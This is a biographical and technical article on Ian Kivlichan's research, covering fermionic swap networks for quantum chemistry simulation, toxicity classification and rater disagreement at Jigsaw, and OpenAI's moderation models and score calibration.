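# Ian Kivlichan: from quantum simulation to Jigsaw and OpenAI

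## Quantum simulation research at Harvard

Ian D. Kivlichan has worked on quantum algorithms for chemistry and, later, on machine learning for online comments and the safety of language models. His quantum papers date from 2016 to 2020. He wrote the early ones at Harvard University, in the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group, and by February 2018 he listed Google as a second affiliation. He changed fields with his first paper from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. A bibliographic page, *Ian D. Kivlichan*, lists work on toxic comments in 2023 and two OpenAI publications in 2024, one on rule-based rewards and the other the system card for the o1 model.

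### Why electrons are hard to compute

The behaviour of a molecule or material depends largely on the energies its electrons can have. Chemists call the states available to a single electron spin-orbitals. Each combines a pattern in space with one of the two directions of electron spin, and holds at most one electron. N spin-orbitals can be filled in 2^N ways. Because electrons repel one another, the true state of all the electrons together is usually a superposition of a great many of these fillings, each with its own weight. For N = 50, describing it takes about 10^15 weights.

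Classical programs get around this with approximations, which work well for many substances but badly for those whose electrons strongly affect one another's motion. Clinton, Cubitt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards near-term quantum simulation of materials*, expect many of the technological applications to involve substances of this second kind.

A quantum computer can hold such a superposition directly, with one qubit per spin-orbital: 1 for occupied, 0 for empty. The program then has to make the qubits evolve as the electrons would. The Hamiltonian, the system's energy function, fixes that evolution. In Kivlichan's best-known work it has the form

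H = Σ T(p,q) a†(p) a(q) + Σ U(p) n(p) + Σ V(p,q) n(p) n(q)

The first sum moves electrons from orbital q to orbital p ("hopping"). The second is the pull of the nuclei. The third is the repulsion between electrons, where n(p) is 1 if orbital p holds an electron and 0 if not.

A quantum computer has no single gate for the whole Hamiltonian, which is a sum of parts, so the program applies the parts one after another, each for a short time, and repeats the round. Each round is called a Trotter step. For a Hamiltonian with two parts, A and B, r rounds covering a total time t leave an error of at most t²‖AB − BA‖/(2r), so doubling the number of rounds halves the bound. Low, Su and colleagues (2022) derive this bound in *On the complexity of implementing Trotter steps*. Another routine, phase estimation, extracts an energy from the evolution.

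The hardware limits how long the program can run. A circuit's depth is its number of layers, with gates on separate qubits counted as simultaneous. Qubits lose their state quickly, which limits the depth, and Clinton and colleagues add that errors spread from qubit to qubit as layers accumulate. Many machines are also wired so that two-qubit gates can act only on neighbouring qubits, and a program that needs distant qubits to interact must use extra layers to bring their contents together.

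### The fermionic swap network

*Quantum Simulation of Electronic Structure with Linear Depth and Connectivity* (Kivlichan, McClean and colleagues, 2018) addressed both circuit depth and the connections between qubits. Electrons are fermions, so exchanging two of them reverses the sign of the quantum state. Qubits do not have this property, so the program must supply the sign changes.

The standard way to do so, the Jordan-Wigner encoding, puts the spin-orbitals in a line. A hop between orbitals p and q picks up a minus sign for every occupied orbital between them, so it becomes an operation on |p − q| + 1 qubits. A hop between neighbours involves two qubits, while a hop from one end of a 100-orbital line to the other involves all 100. Any ordering of N orbitals makes only N − 1 pairs neighbours, but the Hamiltonian can contain hops between all N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Each repulsion term involves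 only two qubits, but on a machine whose qubits are connected in a line, those two must still be adjacent.

The solution was to keep changing the order of the orbitals. A fermionic swap gate exchanges two neighbouring orbitals in the line. Like an ordinary swap, it turns 01 into 10 and 10 into 01 and leaves 00 unchanged, but it multiplies 11 by −1, the sign change that exchanging two electrons requires. The gate changes which orbital each qubit represents without moving the qubits. It came from earlier work on tensor networks, a family of methods for simulating quantum systems on classical computers.

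The network applies these gates in alternating layers. The first layer swaps positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on; the next swaps 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. After N layers the order has reversed, and every orbital has crossed every other exactly once. With four orbitals it goes like this:

| Layer | Pairs that meet | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1234 |
| 1 | 1–2 and 3–4 | 2143 |
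| 2 | 1–4 | 2413 |
| 3 | 2–4 and 1–3 | 4231 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 4321 |

All six pairs have met after four layers and six gates. When two orbitals meet, the circuit performs their hop, repulsion and swap on the same two qubits. Any sequence of operations on two qubits is equivalent to a single two-qubit gate, so the swap adds no gates. A complete Trotter step therefore has depth N and uses N(N − 1)/2 two-qubit gates, with qubits connected only in a line. A real machine may need up to three native entangling gates for each of these, so it may use more layers. Including the effect of the nuclei takes only one extra layer of single-qubit rotations. Running the network forwards and then backwards gives a more accurate, second-order step.

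The best earlier method for this kind of Hamiltonian needed a two-dimensional grid of qubits, a swap network of depth 2N and repeated use of a computationally demanding quantum Fourier transform to handle the hopping. The new circuit did not need the transform, and on a line of qubits it handled the Hubbard model, a simplified picture of electrons hopping on a lattice, with depth proportional to √N.

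This form of H, with roughly N² terms, assumes a suitable choice of orbitals, such as one built from plane waves. The Gaussian orbitals common in chemistry give roughly N⁴ terms, each involving up to four orbitals. Orbitals of the first kind suit periodic materials well, but a single molecule needs more of them than Gaussian orbitals for the same accuracy. *Generalized swap networks for near-term quantum computing* (2019) later extended the swap network from pairs of orbitals to groups of k, with a depth that grows as N^(k−1), or N³ for groups of four.

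The 2018 paper's second result is a method for preparing the simulation's initial state. This state should be reasonably close to the one of interest, and the usual choice is a Slater determinant, the simplest many-electron state that respects the sign rule. Preparing one means changing from one set of orbitals to another, a change described by an N × N matrix. Kivlichan and colleagues broke that matrix into Givens rotations, each of which mixes two adjacent rows and sets one entry to zero. Rotations on separate rows can run at the same time, so the full change of orbitals has depth 2N − 3. Treating the two spin directions in parallel reduces this to N − 3. Rotations among empty orbitals have no effect on the state, and leaving them out reduces the depth to at most N/2, again with the qubits arranged in a line.

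### Whether the Trotter step is optimal

Kivlichan and his coauthors conjectured that a Trotter step for such a Hamiltonian needs at least N(N − 1)/2 two-qubit gates, even on a machine where every qubit connects to every other. They reasoned that without hopping, the step reduces to a separate phase gate, with its own arbitrary angle, for every pair of qubits, and that such a collection seems unlikely to simplify. They left a formal proof as an open problem.

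Low and colleagues later proved that, in the case without hopping and for arbitrary coefficients, the number of gates must grow as N² up to a logarithmic factor. This confirms the scaling, but the proof cannot exclude a circuit with, say, half as many gates, so the exact count remains a conjecture.

The conjecture in the 2018 paper applies to "arbitrary coefficients", meaning coefficients with no structure, a condition stated in the body of the paper but not in its abstract. The Coulomb repulsion between real electrons is highly structured, and Low and colleagues exploit that structure to build Trotter steps whose gate count grows far more slowly than N². The swap network is therefore not optimal for large enough systems of chemical interest. It is unclear how large those systems must be, because Low and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant factors in their method, and the swap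 network's simplicity is a major advantage on small machines.

The answer is firmer for depth. Clinton and colleagues considered Hamiltonians with hopping between all pairs of orbitals and assumed that each interaction needs at least one two-qubit gate between qubits belonging to its two orbitals. Each layer can then handle at most N/2 pairs, so all N(N − 1)/2 pairs need at least N − 1 layers if N is even and N if it is odd. This bound holds for any encoding that fits the assumption, including ones unlike Jordan-Wigner. For four orbitals, the bound is three layers and the network uses four.

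In *Optimal Fermionic swap networks for Hubbard models* (2020), Hagge counted swaps and interactions separately and reached a compatible result. To interact, two orbitals need only become neighbours, not change places, so N − 2 layers of swaps are enough, and no swap network can work with fewer. In the example above, 2 and 3 start as neighbours and could interact immediately. For the Hubbard model, however, Hagge improved on the 2018 paper's arrangement by interleaving the diagonals of the lattice instead of its rows.

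The technique has since run on quantum hardware. *Fermionic dynamics on a trapped-ion quantum computer beyond exact classical simulation* (2025) reports a lattice simulation with an optimised swap network that merges some hopping terms with fermionic swaps, the same kind of merging that makes the 2018 circuit compact.

### The other quantum papers

Kivlichan earlier co-wrote two papers with "exponentially more precise" in their titles, both led by Ryan Babbush of Google, that approximate the evolution by a truncated Taylor series instead of Trotter steps. The number of operations in a Trotter method grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, while the number in the series method grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε. Kivlichan was third author of the first paper (2016), which uses one qubit per orbital, and fourth author of the second (published in 2018), which records which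 orbitals the electrons occupy.

He was first author of a more sceptical study, *Bounding the costs of quantum simulation of many-body physics in real space* (2016), written with Babbush, Aspuru-Guzik and Nathan Wiebe, who was then at Microsoft. It placed the particles on a grid of points instead of using orbitals. For a fixed grid spacing, the number of pairwise interactions to compute grows roughly as η², where η is the number of particles, compared with η⁵ for earlier methods. In the worst case, however, the spacing has to shrink exponentially as particles are added, and the paper gives an example of a quantum state for which this happens. The exponential advantage of the quantum computer can then disappear.

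For smoother states that never become sharply localised, they recovered a polynomial complexity of about η⁷t³/ε². They pointed out that comparing this with η⁵ is unfair, because the η⁵ figure leaves out the error from using a finite set of orbitals. They also noted that the quantities chemists usually want, such as bond lengths, may be much less sensitive to the grid than their worst-case measure.

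Kivlichan was third author, after Peter O'Malley and Babbush, on the 2016 experiment on molecular energies, which used a small superconducting processor to calculate the energy of the hydrogen molecule. He then worked on two software projects. qTorch, on which he was fourth author, simulates quantum circuits on classical computers by contracting tensor networks. OpenFermion is an open-source package that turns problems about electrons into a form a quantum computer can run. Jarrod McClean of Google led it, and Kivlichan was second author on the 2017 preprint and fourth on the version published in 2020.

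He was also the seventh author of "Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing", a 60-page survey published in *Chemical Reviews* in 2019, according to the reference list of *TFermion*, a later paper on gate costs. The survey is his most cited quantum publication. Exaly's *Ian D Kivlichan publications by year* (2024) counted 748 citations for it in February 2024, compared with 243 for the swap-network paper and 214 for OpenFermion.

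Kivlichan's last first-author quantum paper, *Improved Fault-Tolerant Quantum Simulation of Condensed-Phase Correlated Electrons via Trotterization* (Kivlichan, Gidney and colleagues, 2019; last revised July 2020), again studied Trotter steps and examined the resources they would need on an error-corrected machine. Craig Gidney of Google had also worked on the swap network. On such a machine, the number of T and Toffoli gates matters more than depth, because these gates consume specially prepared states that take substantial resources to make. Rotations by arbitrary angles are the main source of T gates, since the machine has to build each rotation from many of them.

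One technique, based on an earlier idea of Gidney's, reduces the number of rotations in a circuit. Suppose a circuit rotates three qubits by the same angle θ. The combined effect depends only on how many of the three are 1, so the circuit can compute that number in binary and rotate its two digits by θ and 2θ, which takes two rotations instead of three. In general, n equal rotations can be replaced with about log₂ n, but this requires some spare qubits and a few extra gates that use fewer resources than rotations.

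The larger gain came from reconsidering how accurate the answer has to be. Chemists usually want a molecule's total energy to within a fixed amount. For a solid, the useful quantity is often the energy per unit cell, and then the permitted error in the total may grow with the size of the system. For the Hubbard model the cost goes roughly as (N/ΔE)^(3/2), where ΔE is the permitted error. If ΔE grows in proportion to N, the cost stays about constant, up to some 100,000 spin-orbitals. The estimates below assume one physical error per thousand operations:

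| System | Permitted error | Logical qubits | T gates | Physical qubits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbard model, 8 × 8 | 0.5% of total energy | 160 | 9.9 million | 330,000 | 17 minutes |
| Hubbard model, 8 × 8 | fixed (1/100 of the hopping strength) | 160 | 2.1 billion | 470,000 | 59 hours |
| Electron gas, 5 × 5 × 5 | 0.5% of total energy | 378 | 33 million | 730,000 | 1.5 hours |
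| Electron gas, 5 × 5 × 5 | fixed (0.0016 hartree) | 378 | 8.4 billion | 1.1 million | 380 hours |

The main claim, that a few hundred thousand physical qubits could take under an hour to solve problems beyond classical computers, thus depends on accepting the looser error target. For a fixed error, Kivlichan and colleagues judged the rival methods based on linear combinations of unitaries more practical. However, their resource estimates may be too high, because they rest on upper bounds for the Trotter error that they considered very pessimistic, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

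The swap network needed fewer resources than a Trotter step that switches between position and momentum for Hubbard lattices whose side is not a power of two, such as 10 × 10. The switching step needed fewer for the other systems in the resource estimates.

The author lists also show that Kivlichan's time at Harvard overlapped with his work at Google. The real-space paper lists Harvard's departments of chemistry and physics. The swap-network paper, dated February 2018, lists Google in Venice, California, and Harvard chemistry, and the Trotterization paper still lists Google and Harvard physics in 2020. Aspuru-Guzik had left for Toronto by then; according to the University of Toronto's *Alán Aspuru-Guzik* page, his Harvard professorship ended in 2018. None of the papers gives a date for a Harvard degree.

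## Detecting toxic comments at Google's Jigsaw

Kivlichan's first publication on online comments dates from December 2020, five months after the last revision of his final quantum paper. *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2* (Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan, 2020) describes their team's entries for two tasks at EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language software. One of the tasks was to detect hate speech and stereotypes in Italian social media posts. All three gave Google Jigsaw in New York as their address, so Kivlichan had joined the unit by then, though no source gives his starting date.

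Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas, a "think/do tank" under Jared Cohen, who had worked at the US State Department. Google renamed it in 2016 and expanded its work to include problems such as violent extremism, online censorship and digital attacks. Jigsaw had only about 50 employees when Rieder and Skop (2021) studied Perspective API, its main product against online abuse, in *The fabrics of machine moderation*. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, it developed Perspective, a service that other programs can call, with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team.

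### How Perspective works

Perspective gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The score does not measure severity, so a comment scored 0.9 may be milder than one scored 0.6, even though a reader is more likely to find it toxic.

The scores come from a classifier, a program that learns a category from labelled examples. At least ten paid raters placed each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their answers into a single label. Training then adjusted a neural network until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible, so that it could score comments no rater had seen. Other scores cover insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

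Each publisher decides what to do with the scores. Some publishers sort comments by score for their human moderators, or publish low-scoring comments without review. The Spanish newspaper *El País* used the scores to warn people before they posted. *The New York Times* gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments and helped design a tool that lets moderators handle comments with similar scores in bulk. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because the classifier would always make some mistakes. In a press release, Jigsaw (2021) reported traffic of 500 million requests a day.

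Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. The closure also affects researchers who used Perspective as a measuring instrument. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from it for language research, computational social science and the evaluation of language models.

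### Choosing comments for human review

A busy site receives more comments than its moderators can read, so software has to choose which ones they see and decide the rest itself. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) examines how the software should choose. Kivlichan, Zi Lin and Jeremiah Liu contributed equally to the paper. Lin and Liu were at Google Research, and the fourth author, Lucy Vasserman, was at Jigsaw.

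A common practice is to rank comments by their toxicity score p and send moderators the highest. The alternative is to rank them by uncertainty, p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If one comment scores 0.98 and another scores 0.52, the toxicity ranking puts the 0.98 comment first. The uncertainty ranking reverses the order, because the 0.98 comment's uncertainty is only 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, compared with 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496 for the other. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the software would be wrong to call the 0.52 comment toxic 48% of the time, but wrong about the 0.98 comment only 2% of the time, so a moderator who reads the 0.98 comment will almost always confirm what the software would have decided.

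A short formula gives the benefit of review:

system accuracy = model accuracy + fraction reviewed × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong. The formula holds because the final decision is right if the model was right, or if a moderator reviewed a comment the model got wrong. Suppose the model is right about 90% of comments, moderators review 10% of them, and the model was wrong about half of those reviewed. The moderators then correct 5% of all comments, and accuracy rises to 95%. If they had reviewed a random 10%, the model would have been wrong about only about a tenth of those, and accuracy would have reached 91%.

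Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when toxic comments are rare, because one that labels every comment harmless will still score well. Kivlichan and his coauthors therefore preferred AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. They also defined a version of AUROC for the model and moderators together.

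The researchers trained classifiers on comments written on Wikipedia discussion pages between 2004 and 2015, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments posted to about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. They included the news comments because a working moderation system constantly has to handle topics and slang that were missing from its training data. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic.

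All five methods they compared started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018:

- **Single model:** one BERT classifier, with its score used as it stands.
- **Monte Carlo dropout:** the average of ten runs of one classifier, with random parts of the network switched off each time.
- **Deep ensemble:** the average of ten separately trained classifiers.
- **SNGP:** a classifier modified to behave approximately like a Gaussian process, a statistical model with a built-in estimate of its own uncertainty.
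- **SNGP ensemble:** the average of several SNGP classifiers.

Averaging matters because a single classifier can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. If half the classifiers in an ensemble score a comment 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the comment goes to the top of the uncertainty ranking.

They trained every method with both the standard objective and "focal loss", which gives less weight to easy examples. The table below shows the results on the news comments. "Error detection" measures how well the uncertainty score identifies the classifier's mistakes. Higher is better in every column.

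| Method | AUROC, standard | AUROC, focal | Error detection, standard | Error detection, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.780 | 0.801 | 0.358 | 0.302 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.781 | 0.801 | 0.371 | 0.319 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.304 |
| SNGP | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.366 | 0.318 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.366 | 0.321 |

On Wikipedia comments, every method had an AUROC of about 0.97. With standard training, AUROC fell by roughly 0.19 on news sites. The differences between methods were far smaller than this drop. Focal loss recovered a little of the lost AUROC but made the uncertainty scores worse at finding errors. Accuracy rose on the news sites, from 92.3% to 96.3% for the single model with standard training, but labeling every news comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate.

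On Wikipedia comments, ranking by uncertainty instead of toxicity improved the combined AUROC more than any change of modeling method did, at every review fraction tested, from 0.1% to 20%. Kivlichan and colleagues put the overall gain at more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency, but only about 0.01 in the combined AUROC.

The toxicity ranking did better than the uncertainty ranking on some measures. Most of the classifiers' mistakes were harmless comments flagged as toxic, and moderators who work far enough down the toxicity ranking will find many of these. On the news comments, with standard training, the toxicity ranking became more efficient once moderators could read about 2% of comments. By the formula above, higher review efficiency also means higher accuracy. The toxicity ranking therefore suits a site that mainly wants to avoid removing harmless comments, though it may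 let more toxic ones through. For sites where a person must approve every removal, the researchers suggested trying a mix of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments.

These results all come from a simulation in which moderators never make mistakes. The researchers called this a simplifying assumption and listed trials with real moderators as future work. Moderator errors would reduce the benefit. In the worked example, accuracy would reach 93% instead of 95% if moderators misjudged a fifth of the comments they read. The assumption may also favour the uncertainty ranking, which sends moderators the hardest cases. A careful reader can settle comments that score near 0.5 because they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, but some comments score near 0.5 because people disagree about them, and a moderator's verdict doesn't resolve that disagreement.

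### Raters who disagree

Kivlichan's next papers were about that disagreement. Earlier studies had found that Perspective tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English, and that it was more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) tested whether raters' identities affect the labels such classifiers learn from. Kivlichan was the second author, with Nitesh Goyal of Google Research and Rachel Rosen and Vasserman of Jigsaw.

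A contractor recruited three groups of raters in the United States, aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group of people who were neither. All three groups rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were chosen to mention neither. Five people from each group rated each comment, producing 382,500 annotations in all.

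The average differences were small. The table gives the odds that the control group would apply a label, divided by the odds for each other group. A figure below 1 means the control group was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control vs LGBTQ raters | Control vs African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
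| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

The groups disagreed more on individual comments than these averages suggest, because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On about 12% of comments, the control group's mean toxicity rating differed from that of the African American or LGBTQ group by at least one point on the four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups' means were equal.

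One comment read, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ raters called it toxic, but none of the control raters did.

Identity explains only part of this. With five raters to a group, even two groups drawn from the same population would sometimes differ by a full point. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, including Kivlichan, later measured agreement in the same data in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.20 to 0.27. Agreement between the control group and either of the others was more than 80% as high as agreement within the groups. Most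 of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, whatever their group.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each group's ratings. On HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate speech detection, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control group's, 0.709 for the African American group's and 0.664 for Perspective. On the standard test set of news comments, the LGBTQ group's classifier came last with 0.869, while Perspective scored 0.974. But ordinary crowd raters had labeled that test set, so a classifier trained on another group's ratings would score lower wherever the groups disagreed. Goyal and colleagues argued that people who rank classifiers should state according to whom they are best.

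The 2021 study of moderators has the same problem, because it used labels from the same collection of news comments as the correct answers. When five raters split three to two, a majority vote makes the three raters' label the correct one, and a moderator who agrees with the other two counts as wrong. If those two belong to the group that the comment is about, the vote may have discarded the better-informed opinion. Using separate groups of raters makes such cases visible, but Goyal and colleagues did not settle what a site should do when the groups disagree.

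In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) proposed that anyone who builds a dataset should record who the raters are and how the labels were produced. Their framework is a list of questions for five stages, from wording the task to maintaining the finished dataset. The questions cover topics such as which viewpoints the builders sought out, what they paid, and how individual answers relate to the published labels. Kivlichan was second author, and most of the others, including Mark Díaz, Emily Denton and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, worked at Google Research. The paper includes a hypothetical example but does not test whether using the framework leads to better datasets.

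In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) sorted the causes of disagreement into four groups: differences between raters, difficult comments, unclear instructions and chance. They wanted to preserve honest differences of opinion and remove the effects of misclicks, haste or missing context. More time and information should reduce the unwanted disagreement and leave honest differences unchanged, but they acknowledged that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a rater who skims for swear words gives the same answer as one who sincerely objects to swearing.

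Experience does not remove the disagreement either. Dutta and colleagues asked ten people who had worked with subjective data to rate 50 comments. Agreement on toxicity was 0.27 among the six with at least five years' experience and 0.40 among the four with one year. The sample is too small to show that experience makes people disagree more, but even the higher figure is modest. The researchers also trained a language model to imitate individual raters instead of the majority. It performed poorly with fewer than about 100 training examples and improved as the number rose to 400, but the improvement did not carry over to the ten raters.

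Both 2023 papers appeared in November. Dutta and colleagues listed Kivlichan at Google, with a personal email address, while Zhang and colleagues listed him at OpenAI.

### One standard for many sites

Rieder and Skop objected more broadly that when many publishers use Perspective, they also adopt the idea of a healthy conversation built into it, and standards that once varied from site to site may converge. They argued that even a perfectly accurate classifier would not solve this, because someone must first decide what counts as toxic. They added that the word "toxic" does not distinguish between trolling, intent to harm and justified outrage.

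The study by Goyal and colleagues supports part of this criticism. Its measurements show that the choice of raters changes the labels and the resulting classifier, and that Perspective's scores were closer to the control group's for most of the comments it examined closely. The study also points to a partial remedy, since a service could offer classifiers trained on different groups of raters and let each site choose. The site would still make that choice, rather than the people its commenters talk about. All of the raters lived in the United States, so the study does not address the worry that such tools spread American norms.

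Rieder and Skop also worried that publishers were becoming dependent on Google, and asked what would happen if the company stopped the project. Publishers that still rely on Perspective have until the end of December 2026 to replace it. The annotations from the three groups of raters depend less on the service, because Goyal and colleagues released all 382,500 publicly and others can train classifiers on them.

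## Moderation models at OpenAI

Kivlichan's earliest known link to OpenAI is an acknowledgment in the company's post *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation*, published on August 15, 2023. Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone wrote the post and thanked Kivlichan and four other people. The acknowledgment does not prove that he worked there, since Dave Willner, who was also thanked, had recently left the company. One of Kivlichan's two papers from November 2023 lists him at OpenAI, and the other, by Dutta and colleagues, lists him at Google. The Google affiliation probably records where he did the work, since his seven Google coauthors gave company email addresses and he did not. He had moved to OpenAI by November 2023, and probably by August.

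### Labelling from a written policy

Weng, Goel and Vallone described a way to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to develop and apply moderation rules:

1. Experts write a policy, pick a small number of examples and label them according to it.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts study the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for its reasons, and clarify the policy where it is ambiguous.
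4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy satisfies them.
5. If the volume of content is large, they can train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

Suppose a policy forbids advice on stealing cars, and one example asks how to open a locked car without the key. The expert assumes the person asking owns the car and allows the question, but GPT-4 marks it as a violation. The policy doesn't cover this case, so the experts add a rule about owners and run the test again. OpenAI said the method cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

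Kivlichan's work at Jigsaw treated much of the disagreement between raters as honest difference of opinion. OpenAI's moderation method treats a disagreement between GPT-4 and an expert as a sign that the policy needs clearer wording. This should make the labels more consistent, but they follow the standard of the people who wrote the policy.

Semafor reported at the time that OpenAI had found GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. OpenAI also conceded that the model's judgments could reflect biases from training, and that people would have to keep checking the results.

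Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* raised two further problems. A language model can give different answers to the same input, which is awkward in moderation, where users already complain of unequal treatment. And when GPT-4 explains a label, nobody can tell whether the explanation is accurate. This matters less for drafting a policy, where the next round of labelling shows whether the new wording helped, than for explaining a removal to a user, which European Union law requires platforms to do in most cases.

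### The 2024 moderation model

OpenAI has offered developers a free service for checking content, the Moderation API, since 2022. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a new model for the service on September 26, 2024. It lists Kivlichan first among six authors, followed by Justyn Harriman, Cameron Raymond, Meghan Shah, Shraman Ray Chaudhuri and Keren Gu-Lemberg, but does not specify each author's contribution.

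The model, omni-moderation-latest, is a version of GPT-4o adapted for classification. A developer sends it text, an image or both, and it returns an overall flag. For each of 13 categories, it also returns a yes-or-no answer, a score between 0 and 1, and whether the score applies to the text, the image or both. A frame from a war film, for example, gets a violence score above 0.8.

Six categories cover images: violence, graphic violence, self-harm, intent to self-harm, instructions for self-harm, and sexual content. The model checks only text for the other seven, so an image sent without text scores 0 on them. A racist cartoon sent without text, for example, would score 0 for hate. In 2024 OpenAI said it was working to extend image support to more categories, but its developer guide still listed the same six in November 2026.

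Two of the text categories were new. "Illicit" covers advice or instructions for wrongdoing, such as "how to shoplift", and "illicit/violent" covers the same when it involves violence or getting a weapon. Perspective had no equivalent; it scored comments for rudeness and threats, but a user can politely ask a chatbot for help with a crime.

### Calibrated scores

OpenAI also calibrated the scores so that developers could read them as probabilities. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the messages that score 0.8 for violence violate the violence policy. An uncalibrated model can still rank messages well, but a score of 0.8 might correspond to a 95% chance of a violation in one category and 40% in another. A developer would then have to label many examples to find a sensible threshold for each category.

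With calibrated scores, the threshold follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful message and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M)

A service that considers a missed suicide threat nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag every message that scores above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The scores also help with planning, because about 300 of every 1,000 messages that score about 0.3 should be violations. Kivlichan's 2021 method for choosing which comments moderators should read also relied on scores matching actual frequencies.

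OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a figure for how well calibrated the scores are. Calibration can also fail when the mix of content changes. If violations are much rarer on a site than in the data OpenAI used, fewer than 80% of the messages that score 0.8 there may be violations. OpenAI expected the scores to stay more consistent across future models, but it warns in its current guide that rules relying on them may need recalibration as the model changes. Developers with a lot at stake should check the scores against a labelled sample from their own site.

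### The test in 40 languages

OpenAI compared the new model with its predecessor on an internal test in 40 languages, using the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises recall but usually reduces precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the share of harmful items in the test, so 0.05 if 5% are harmful.

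The new model scored 42% higher overall and improved in 39 of the 40 languages. In languages with little training data, such as Khmer and Swati, the gain was 70%. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). Since AUPRC cannot exceed 1, the old model's score for Telugu must have been below 0.16, so the multiple mostly reflects how poorly the old model did in Telugu. The new model also did better in nine languages other than English, including Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese, than the old one had done in English, which is a more useful result for developers.

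Outsiders cannot check these results, because OpenAI did not release the test set. OpenAI described the set as "hard", so the scores do not show how the model performs on ordinary traffic. The scores also provide no evidence about calibration, because AUPRC depends only on how a model ranks items.

### Training data and stated limits

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) gives more detail about the training data, which included public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. OpenAI built the dataset in repeated rounds, combining de-identified real-world data, expert labels and synthetic examples. It also used active learning, in which the model helps choose the examples that people label next.

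The document also gives results by category, for text only:

| Category | Covers images | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Yes | 0.950 |
| Sexual/minors | No | 0.872 |
| Violence | Yes | 0.875 |
| Violence/graphic | Yes | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | Yes | 0.841 |
| Self-harm/intent | Yes | 0.826 |
| Self-harm/instructions | Yes | 0.673 |
| Harassment | No | 0.832 |
| Harassment/threatening | No | 0.637 |
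| Hate | No | 0.790 |
| Hate/threatening | No | 0.711 |
| Illicit | No | 0.747 |
| Illicit/violent | No | 0.725 |

Some of the lowest scores are for the most serious material, such as threats and instructions for self-harm. These categories may be rarer in the test data, which lowers AUPRC even when a model separates harmful from harmless items equally well. The document has no results for images, and OpenAI ran all the evaluations on datasets available in September 2024.

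OpenAI acknowledged that the model may score a sentence differently depending on which group it mentions. To reduce this bias, the company generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling the gap with a group of people makes the sentence hateful, while filling it with an object such as "black blanket" makes it harmless. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version raised its average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

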